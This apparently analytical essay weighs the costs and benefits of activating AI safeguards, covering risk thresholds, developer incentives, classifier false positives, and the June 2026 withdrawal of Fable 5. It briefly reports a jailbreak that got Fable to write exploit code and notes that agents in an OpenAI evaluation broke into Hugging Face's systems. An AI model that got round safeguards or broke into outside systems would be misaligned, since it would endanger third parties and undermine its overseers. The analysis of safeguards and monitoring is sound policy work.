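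Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because risk thresholds concern the harm itself. A capability is only a proxy for harm, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Risk thresholds can also measure different hazards in the same units. If a company sets separate capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, it may accept far more expected harm from one than from the other without noticing. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable.

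The risk is hard to estimate because there have been few incidents to learn from and the relevant knowledge is divided. Developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about potential attackers. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

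A risk threshold can be converted into a probability cutoff. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 120 expected deaths a year, and an unprotected model with the dangerous capability would add 12,000. The developer must apply a safeguard if the probability of the capability exceeds 120/12,000, or 1%. This calculation doesn't require the cost of the safeguard, but somebody has to justify the limit of 120 deaths. Regulators in other industries have set very different limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

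They also list the ratio of false negatives to false positives as one of the value judgements behind any risk threshold. Many industries make this judgement with two limits. Above the upper limit, a risk is unacceptable no matter how much it costs to reduce. Between the two limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If a regulator took that to mean ten times the benefit, the cutoff between the limits would be a tenth of $C/(eL)$.

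### Who bears the loss

So far $L$ has meant the loss to everyone. A developer that considers only its own interests will count only the part it bears, such as lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation.

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and would prevent an expected loss of 100 if the model has the capability. For the public, the safeguard is worth its cost when the probability of the capability is above 1/100, or 1%. If the developer pays the whole cost but bears only a tenth of the loss, or 10, its cutoff is 1/10, or 10%. At a probability of 5%, the safeguard would prevent an expected public loss of 5 at a cost of 1, but it would save the developer only 0.5, so the developer leaves it off. Better tests wouldn't remove this disagreement, because the developer and the public can agree on the 5% and still disagree about the safeguard.

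The developer may not bear the whole cost of the safeguard either. If users bear half of it through slower answers and wrongly blocked requests, the developer's cutoff falls to 5%. In general,

$$p^*_{\text{developer}} = \frac{s_C}{s_L} \times p^*_{\text{public}}$$

where $s_C$ is the developer's share of the safeguard's cost and $s_L$ is its share of the loss. The two cutoffs match only when the shares are equal.

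Legal liability raises $s_L$, but only up to what the developer can pay. The 2.5 million deaths in Righetti's central case, at $8.75 million each, come to about $22 trillion. No company could pay that, so even a developer with unlimited legal liability would escape most of the loss through bankruptcy. The gap between the developer's loss and the public's is therefore probably widest for the worst disasters.

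### When other developers carry on

Even a developer that cared about the whole public loss might doubt that its own restraint would reduce that loss. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. According to GovAI, the policy also required the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Version 3.0 replaced these commitments with the present split between the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic explained that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. As an example, it cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

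The central argument is that one company's pause may not reduce total risk if the others continue. The company that paused also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument concerns $e$ in the cutoff formula. Suppose the safeguard in the last example would prevent a loss of 100 if attackers had no alternative, but 90% of them could switch to a rival's equally capable, unprotected model. The safeguard would then prevent a loss of only 10, and both cutoffs would rise tenfold.

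| | No alternative model | 90% of attackers can switch |
|---|---|---|
| **Cutoff for the public** | 1% | 10% |
| **Cutoff for a developer bearing a tenth of the loss** | 10% | 100% |

In the bottom right cell, the developer wouldn't gain from the safeguard even if it were certain that its model was dangerous.

If a pause increased the expected loss by handing the lead to a careless rival, no probability of danger would justify it. Filters are much less likely to have that effect, because they let development continue. Anthropic says it introduced its ASL-3 protections alone and at reasonable cost, and under version 3.4 of its policy it keeps them regardless of what competitors do. The collective-action argument therefore supports a high cutoff for pausing more strongly than it supports one for filtering.

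Critics have a strong reply that the argument can be self-fulfilling. For example, two developers might both have models with the capability, and each could install a safeguard at a cost of 1. Attackers will use whichever model is unprotected, so the public avoids a loss of 100 only if both developers install one. If each expects the other not to, each is right that its own safeguard would prevent nothing. Neither installs one, so the developers save 2 in total and the public loses 100. Each would be right to install a safeguard if it could rely on the other to do the same. Koessler and colleagues describe the same danger, that a company that allows for its competitors' future models may behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

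Anthropic tries to avoid this trap by making conditional promises in its policy. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match their overall risk reduction, delaying development if necessary. It will also delay if it has or is about to have such a model and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. In the two-developer example, neither promise would help unless each company could see what the other was doing.

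The dispute is partly about whether to measure absolute or marginal risk. *Absolute risk* is the total risk that a developer's models pose with its safeguards in place. *Marginal risk* is the risk they add to what already exists, and it can be small simply because competitors' models are dangerous. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk for hazards that AI makes worse rather than creates. But they note that nobody has settled whether the baseline should include current AI systems, the company's own earlier models, or models that competitors are expected to release.

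The choice of baseline matters because each new release can become the baseline for the next. Suppose ten releases in a row each add 0.1 percentage points to the annual probability of an epidemic. Each developer compares its model with the one before and finds the increase tolerable, but together the ten releases add one percentage point, slightly more than the increase in Righetti's main scenario. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that risk can accumulate this way, and that this is more likely if companies measure marginal risk badly.

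Anthropic has adopted some protections against this. In its risk reports, the company must analyse the absolute risk that remains and acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if the marginal risk is small. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to proceed, both the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These rules make the reasoning easier to inspect, but they don't limit how much absolute risk the company may accept.

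Some critics also question how far such promises can be trusted. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic changed its requirements somewhat when they became inconvenient. In the LessWrong discussion *responsible scaling policy v3*, participants disagreed about whether such commitments had ever implied that one company would pause alone. One said they were meant to work through government policy and generally came with "escape clauses". Another thought it odd to read a promise to delay "if needed" as depending on what other groups did. This disagreement matters because a competitor that can't tell what a promise means has little reason to match it.

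### Who should set the cutoff

A developer is a poor choice to set the public's cutoff alone if its private cutoff is 10% and it can raise that further by pointing to its competitors. Most experts seem to agree. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The lowest-rated statement was that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). Letting companies set them now and governments later scored −1.03. The experts also leaned against having governments alone set them (−0.42). They generally preferred to involve several groups, and strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

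Respondents from private companies were less keen than others on basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, averaging −0.08 compared with 0.70. Companies may prefer to keep the public loss out of the calculation, or they may distrust the estimates. In a parallel public consultation with 45 participants, 12 stressed expert assessment in setting thresholds, 8 stressed public consultation, and 13 wanted accountability or liability requirements for systems that exceed a threshold. Schuett and colleagues caution that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable, since it included no question about whether they are.

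Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds, because the choice involves judgements such as how much to value a life. A regulator could set the acceptable risk after consulting the public, developers could propose tests and safeguards that meet it, and outside auditors could check the developers' estimates. The regulator would need enough expertise to notice when a developer had picked a convenient baseline or an optimistic value of $e$.

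A common minimum would also address attackers switching models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum thresholds that all developers would share, though each could set stricter ones. For cyberattacks, Anterola, Ball and colleagues multiply the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success, then compare the totals with and without AI. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add about $68 billion a year in damage. To bring this below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

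The $1 billion figure comes from California and New York laws on catastrophic AI risk. California's law applies it to a single incident, while Anterola and colleagues use it as a rough benchmark for the total cost over a year. They chose many of the inputs themselves, and their total leaves out AI's help to defenders. They show that the cost of public access would still exceed $1 billion a year if the baseline cost of cybercrime were $100 billion a year instead of the $500 billion they assume.

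The proposed minimum doesn't depend on these dollar figures. It would require a developer to add safeguards once its model had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten, so the minimum would have required safeguards for both. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview triggered none under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold.

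The rule applies when the lower confidence limit on the completion rate is above zero, which takes only one completion. But a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time, so the choice of how many attempts to run also determines the miss rate.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that a defensible minimum is not yet possible. They found no test that covers the whole path from planning to attack, can still distinguish between the strongest models, and has been validated across the field. There is also no record of modern attacks to check the estimates against. A common cutoff for this hazard would have to rest on uncertain expert forecasts.

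Even the cyber minimum would need an oversight body that can audit and penalise developers. California's law penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework but not for missing a shared standard, so a company can comply with the law while keeping a cutoff that is too high from the public's point of view.

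## Estimating the cost of an unnecessary activation

The cutoff $C/(eL)$ also depends on $C$, the cost of the safeguard. Several groups share that cost, and only part of it appears in the developer's accounts.

| Cost | Who mainly pays | If the model lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocked or interrupted work** | Users | Just as many blocks, but each may matter less |
| **Extra computing** | The developer, and customers if prices rise | The same cost, all of it wasted |
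| **Security friction** | The developer's own researchers | The same cost, all of it wasted |
| **Delayed release** | The developer and its future customers | The same delay, to a less useful model |
| **Benefits lost to defenders and researchers** | The public | Small, because the model had little special help to offer |

A classifier uses as much computing power on a harmless model as on a dangerous one. The lost benefits vary more, because the skills that make a model dangerous are often the ones that make it useful. When a filter sends security teams back to an older model, they lose little if the new model is no better at finding software flaws, but a lot if it is much better. A correct activation can therefore cause a greater loss of benefits than an unnecessary one.

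To allow for this, let $C_0$ be the safeguard's cost if the model lacks the capability and $C_1$ its cost if the model has it. The cutoff becomes

$$p^* = \frac{C_0}{C_0 + eL - C_1}$$

Suppose a filter costs 20 in computing and nuisance whether or not the model is capable. If the model is capable, the filter also denies defenders 60 in benefits but prevents an expected loss of 200. The filter is worth activating when the probability that the model is capable exceeds 20/(20 + 200 − 80), or about 14%. A developer that counted the full 80 in both cases would set the cutoff at 40% and leave the filter off too often.

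$C$ excludes what the developer has already spent. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams to double the number working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before it launched Claude Fable 5. That effort was part of $C$ when Anthropic was deciding whether to build the safeguards, but not when it decides whether to put the finished safeguards on its next model.

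### Refusals and computing in two generations of classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's first detailed figures for its classifiers, which were trained on synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden requests about chemical weapons. The system refused over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts with the classifiers on, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of inference.

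Both costs have since fallen. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system in which a probe that needs very little computing reads the main model's internal activity during every exchange. It passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier that needs more. Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The system used 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of classifiers. If the previous generation still added about 24% to the computing needed for inference, the new system would add less than 1%. This conversion is rough because the two papers tested different versions of the older system.

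The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the benefit of the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older system, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the improvement came from other changes or from differences in measurement. An intermediate version refused only 0.036%, but used about eight times as much computation as the final one. Security also improved, with testers finding one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older one.

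Monitoring agents can be much more expensive. OpenAI's monitoring of training and evaluations adds roughly 20% to the inference it covers. It passes suspicious activity to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions. OpenAI now runs a similar system whenever an outside customer uses GPT-6 Astra with software tools. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes this as having a "significant compute cost".

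### Why most flags are wrong when attacks are rare

Even a low refusal rate can mean that nearly every refusal is a mistake. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. Only 95 of its roughly 10,095 flags, or 0.9%, are then correct. Halving the false-flag rate to 0.05% would still leave fewer than 2% of flags correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 105,000.

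A filter that blocks about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one is worth using if a harmful request does, on average, more than 105 times as much damage as a false flag. If a false flag costs a user $2 in lost time, stopping a harmful request costs about $210. If a false flag wastes an hour of an engineer's work at $100, stopping a harmful request costs about $10,500. The higher figure would be cheap for stopping help with a biological weapon but expensive for stopping a minor scam.

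A filter that is worthwhile on average can still be too strict. Suppose the developer lowers the filter's cutoff, so that it catches 97 harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.4% of the others. The two extra catches come with 30,000 extra false flags, or 15,000 each. The developer should weigh the harm from those 15,000 false flags, not from the new average of about 410 per catch, against the damage that each extra catch prevents.

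People who use agents will also see false flags more often than the per-request rate suggests. If each request has an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, a session of 200 requests has an 18% chance of at least one. Published rates can be hard to compare because some developers count requests and others count sessions.

### What Claude Fable's filters blocked

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters that covered much more than chemical and biological weapons. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users, with fewer safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. The user therefore lost only the difference in quality between the two models' answers. At launch, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in fewer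 than 5% of sessions on average.

Many of these false positives were deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it considers probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still gets nothing dangerous. It calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Users soon noticed the effects, and in The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that the safeguards were too stringent.

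Biologists probably lost the most. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August it retrained the classifier, and in its tests the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests (those with both good and harmful uses). By the company's later standard, the diversions it eliminated had been unnecessary.

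The change most helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or basic biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. That may be a serious loss, because when Anthropic had outside laboratories test proteins designed by Mythos 5.1, the next version of the unrestricted model, nearly half bound to their targets, compared with 10–15% for typical designs in the field.

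Anthropic defends the broad filter by saying that a more precise one would have taken weeks or months to build, and that nobody could have used Fable 5 in the meantime. If so, the broad filter made caution less disruptive overall, because it affected only the minority of users who work on biology instead of delaying access for everyone. Whether that was a good trade depends partly on how much more those biology users would have gained from Fable than from Opus.

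Security work improved more slowly. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in early September, triggered about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in the company's coding tool. Part of this drop came from a policy change that lets users search for software vulnerabilities but not write code to exploit them. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* still tells people doing routine security work to expect frequent switches to a weaker model.

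Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* includes a rare direct measurement of how much such filters reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, the same model scored 60.9% with lighter safeguards (as Mythos 5.1) and 55.8% with heavier ones (as Fable 5.1). The heavier safeguards therefore lowered the score by about five points, even though a weaker model took over the blocked tasks. The loss in ordinary programming could be smaller or larger, depending on how often the work looks like hacking.

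Anthropic charges for a request even if a biology classifier blocks it before the model has written anything. Anthropic says this rule is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. If another model then answers the request, the user pays for that answer too. The classifiers also scan files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

### Interrupted tasks and delayed work at OpenAI

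OpenAI gave users a similar warning in September 2026, shortly before it released Astra, which it treats as Critical for cybersecurity. It said that extra checks could "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", including defensive security, and could interrupt long-running agents and work with no obvious connection to security. OpenAI expected the checks to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

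How disruptive an interruption is depends on where it happens. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the flagged action and continue. In software that calls the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops, and OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says there is no general way to resume it. The monitor runs slightly behind the agent, so the agent may already have changed files or sent data before the task stops, and someone then has to work out what it left half done. A flag doesn't establish that the agent or the user did anything wrong.

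Restricting a model's strongest security skills also hinders defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own vulnerabilities. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during a single evaluation, which gives some idea of what defenders could do with it. A trusted-access programme can restore some of this benefit to vetted users, but only after they join.

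Stronger safeguards also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. OpenAI said that tighter security in its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many Astra workloads had to wait until engineers had moved them to more isolated systems. Safety and alignment work had priority but was also delayed, so tighter security can slow research that would itself reduce risk.

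Not all of this delay was a cost of activating safeguards for Astra. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after agents in one of its evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI would have needed some of the same security improvements even if Astra had been much less capable, so $C$ includes only the additional cost.

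### The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government order can be much more disruptive than a filter. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

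The order cited national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The bypass came from Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order, so what is publicly known about its grounds comes mostly from Anthropic.

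Anthropic agreed that the underlying model had dangerous cybersecurity skills. The dispute was about whether Fable's safeguards still prevented attackers from using those skills. If the order was a false alarm, the mistake was about the safeguards, and a better test of the model's capabilities would not have prevented it.

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. It also argued that nobody yet knew how to make a model immune to narrow jailbreaks, so requiring companies to recall any model that had a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

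Outside reactions were divided. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, who called the order "cartoonish". Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had clashed with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, replied that a company that calls its product a munition should expect a government to believe it.

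The officials had some reason to worry. They were acting within days of the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test, and worse bypasses might follow the first one reported. These concerns make a stronger case for a quick investigation than for withdrawing both models. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, with its cybersecurity filters already lifted, so a bypass of Fable's filters did not change what those partners could do.

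Anthropic has an obvious interest in its own account, but outsiders can check its central claim by running the same prompts on the weaker models it named. If the claim is correct, the order prevented very little harm from the reported bypass. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to lift the controls, so the reversal alone does not show that they considered the order a mistake.

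Customers lost Anthropic's best models for about 18 days, although older Claude models remained available. Vetted security teams in the United States lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and many foreign partners for longer. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to go public, and Kahn reported that the order could make investors doubt the company's ability to stay at the front of the field. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that Chinese-born researchers would leave American laboratories. The classifier that Anthropic trained to block the Amazon technique also flagged more harmless coding requests, and this continued after the order ended.

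A rough calculation shows when the order would have been justified. If 10 million people each lost $1 a day by using an older model (both figures are invented for illustration), the order cost $180 million over 18 days. Anterola and colleagues estimated that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion in damage a year, or $3.4 billion over 18 days. If the bypass gave attackers the equivalent of unrestricted access, and withdrawal prevented all of that damage, the order was worth its cost as long as the probability of the damage was above about 5%. If the bypass gave them only what other models already offered, the order was not worth its cost, because withdrawal would have prevented no damage.

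### Why these costs are easy to undercount

A low average refusal rate can hide a heavy burden on a few people. Suppose biologists send 1% of the 10 million requests in the earlier example and receive half of the 10,000 false flags. Then 5% of their requests would be blocked, about a hundred times the rate for everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues found some sign of this pattern when their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. Developers should report false flags by field as well as overall.

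Refusal rates can also fall because people give up. A virologist who knows that Fable will pass every question to a weaker model may stop asking, and the research that is never done won't appear in any log. That virologist is also much less likely to complain than one who has just lost an afternoon's work.

Sometimes users can't tell that a safeguard has affected them. Fable 5 launched with hidden restrictions on work to develop large language models. Fortune (2026) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who objected to losing access "in an under the table fashion". Anthropic then said it would make these restrictions visible. Until it did, a researcher who got a poor answer might have blamed the model or the question, and couldn't have reported a false positive they didn't know about.

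Tests of over-refusal can also miss harmless work that safeguards interrupt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests. OpenAI measured this without the separate safeguards that surround the model in normal use, so the result doesn't include work that those safeguards stop. A customer may be interrupted more often even though the model itself refuses less.

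The largest harm missing from an estimate may be delayed discoveries. If a filter stops a model from finding a flaw in a hospital's software, and attackers later use that flaw to break in, the hospital won't know that the filter contributed. Repeated false alarms may also make people less willing to believe the next warning, but that happens too late to be included in the estimate for the current activation.

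Decision-makers who don't bear these costs have little reason to look for them. A government agency that would take much of the blame for an attack, but loses almost nothing when a company withdraws its product, has its own probability cutoff for suspending a model, and that cutoff is close to zero. It may therefore suspend a model on evidence that is much too weak from the public's point of view.

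A developer can have the opposite problem, because its customers notice refusals but not the attacks that were prevented. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how Anthropic's September release addressed complaints about cost, data sharing and needless refusals while the company was preparing to sell shares. Those complaints were useful evidence of over-triggering, but they were also a reason for the company to overweight the costs that paying customers could see.

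### How far the costs can be reversed

The usual reply is that a developer can correct a false alarm, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. Anthropic relied on a version of this argument when it accepted many false positives from its biology filter because the consequences of misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". The company narrowed the filter within two months and the Commerce Department lifted its order in 18 days, but nobody could reverse an engineered epidemic in the same way.

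Reversibility lowers the cutoff only if people discover false alarms sooner than they discover misses. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 a month and would prevent an expected loss of 100 a month if the model is capable. If either mistake lasts a year, the cutoff is 120/1,200, or 10%. If better tests reveal a false alarm after two months but a miss still lasts a year, $C_0$ falls to 20 while $C_1$ stays at 120. The cutoff is then 20/(20 + 1,200 − 120), or about 1.8%.

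If the developer would catch either mistake after two months, the cutoff goes back to 10%. That assumption is more plausible for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, where the developer can watch for misuse and add a filter overnight. It is much less plausible when the model gives an attacker instructions for making a pathogen, which the attacker can keep, or when the developer has published the model's weights, the files needed to run it.

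Somebody also has to look for false alarms. The June order rested on a specific technique that Anthropic and the government could test together, but a filter that a developer installs because of a vague worry may stay for years, because a lack of attacks doesn't show that it is unnecessary. Setting a review date and running new tests before it would limit $C_0$.

Some of the harm caused by caution is also permanent. Restoring access doesn't undo a data theft that happened while a security team was waiting, or bring back a patient who died before a delayed treatment arrived. These losses are harder to trace than those from an attack, and each is far smaller than an epidemic, but a developer should still include them in $C$ at their full value. The permanence of a catastrophe likewise belongs in $L$. A developer that sets $L$ high because deaths are irreversible would count that fact twice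 if it also used it to justify ignoring $C$.

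## Setting the standard of evidence for a descriptive level

When a researcher awards a descriptive level too soon, the damage is mostly to the credibility of the scale and of the researcher. No filter blocks anyone's work, and no company delays a release. Lost credibility is harder to put a dollar value on than computing power. The 90% cutoff in the earlier worked example follows from assuming that a wrong award does nine times as much harm as a wrongly withheld one. Whether nine is reasonable depends on what premature labels do in practice.

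### What a premature label costs

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", hard questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On Bloom's site, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that did. Nusca (2025) recounts in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that the post soon disappeared and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised.

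The post credited GPT-5 with a different ability from the one it had shown. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces the error to a change of wording. The mathematician Mark Sellke had first written that the problems were "listed as open", and Weil changed this to "previously unsolved", which turned a claim about searching the literature into one about proving theorems. Anyone who relied on the post would have used GPT-5 for the wrong task, and the controversy drew attention away from what The Decoder considered the real story, that GPT-5 was good at finding scattered papers.

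The Decoder also wrote that the incident added to a perception of OpenAI as careless. To see how much such a perception could matter, suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a laboratory is careful and 95% of its claims are true, and a 20% chance that it is careless and only half are. The reader would give the laboratory's next claim an 86% chance of being true. If that claim turns out to be false, the reader's probability that the laboratory is careless rises to 71%, and trust in its next claim falls to 63%. The laboratory then has to make four true claims in a row to regain the reader's original level of trust.

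The figures are invented, and OpenAI recovered faster than they might suggest. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about a problem Erdős posed in 1946, which asks how many pairs of points in a set of a given size in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that the company was more careful this time, and that a group of mathematicians including Bloom reviewed the result in a companion paper. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* described it as the first AI proof that mathematics' top journal would probably have published if humans had produced it alone. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved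 math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day.

Mathematicians didn't need to trust OpenAI in May, because they could check the proof. A false claim therefore probably does only modest lasting harm in a field where experts can check the next one themselves. It should do much more harm when it involves a label such as "AGI", which has no agreed test, because readers must rely mostly on the reputation of whoever awards the label.

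Some harms from a mistaken rating also continue after it is corrected. If a school district signs a three-year contract for a tutoring system because somebody rated it "expert", the district still has to pay after the rating is withdrawn. If a legislature repeals a rule because a scale wrongly rated AI as skilled enough to make the rule unnecessary, restoring it may take years. The researcher who awarded the level suffers neither harm, and so may set the cutoff too low for the people who rely on it.

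### Awarding a level

A researcher should write down the claim before seeing the results, specifying the tasks, the people the model is compared with, the tools and number of attempts it gets, and the success rate it must reach. "GPT-5 finds published proofs that the maintainer of a list has missed" and "GPT-5 proves theorems that nobody has proved" need quite different evidence. The second requires someone to search the literature for existing proofs first, which is the task GPT-5 did well. The Decoder notes that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck knew what the model had contributed but still used the phrase "found solutions", which fits either claim.

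The tests then have to cover everything the claim covers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. Each group of four questions has an original and three variants that test the same skill with different names, order or layout. On a strict measure that requires repeated success on all four questions, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on groups about mathematics and following rules, but 69.9% on groups about seeing. An average over both would be a poor basis for a level that claims elementary competence with text and images.

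Even within one skill, testing a single wording isn't enough. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. A tester who picked one question at random from such a group would have a three-in-four chance of missing the failure.

Test questions need to be new because a model may have seen old ones, with their answers, in training. Kelly and colleagues wrote their own questions and have kept 432 of the 544 private. But new questions can still be an unfair sample. The team included only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, so the scores probably understate how well models handle everyday questions. A developer that builds a test from the tasks in its own demonstrations introduces the opposite bias. For a descriptive level, the tester should draw tasks at random from the stated scope,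 or at least explain how the selection favours one verdict.

The last step is confirmation by people who did not build the model and would be happy to find a mistake. The Riemann proof is a good example because no person could have read it: Alpöge released 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a report on a Chinese science news site, sets out four checks that the Lean community completed within about a day:

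1. The formal statement of the hypothesis came from a standard library, where experts had already reviewed it.
2. Dozens of researchers compiled the code independently and obtained identical output.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved that statement and not some other one.
4. Several independent proof checkers verified the logic.

The first and third checks test whether the proof establishes the intended claim, which is where the Erdős post went wrong. Outsiders can therefore confirm a formal proof quickly, but most capabilities are harder to check. The laboratory trial of novices described earlier took weeks and was still inconclusive.

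### Reliable performance and best-case performance

The choice of measure can favour one error before anyone sets a cutoff. Kelly and colleagues gave each model six attempts at every question. To measure reliability, they calculated the chance that four attempts drawn from the six would all be correct, and multiplied this across the four questions in a group:

$$R = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

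Here $c_j$ is the number of correct answers in six attempts at question $j$, and $R$ is the chance that all 16 drawn attempts succeed. Suppose a model answers three of the four questions correctly every time and the other one five times out of six. It makes one mistake in 24 attempts, so its accuracy is 96%. But $R$ is 5/15, or 33%, while the chance of at least one success in the 16 drawn attempts is 100%.

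The three measures give very different pictures of the same models:

| What counts as success | Average of the five best models | Models out of 18 that reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one of 16 attempts is correct** | 100% | 18 |
| **A single attempt is correct** | 96.9% | 12 |
| **All 16 attempts are correct** | 85.8% | 1 |

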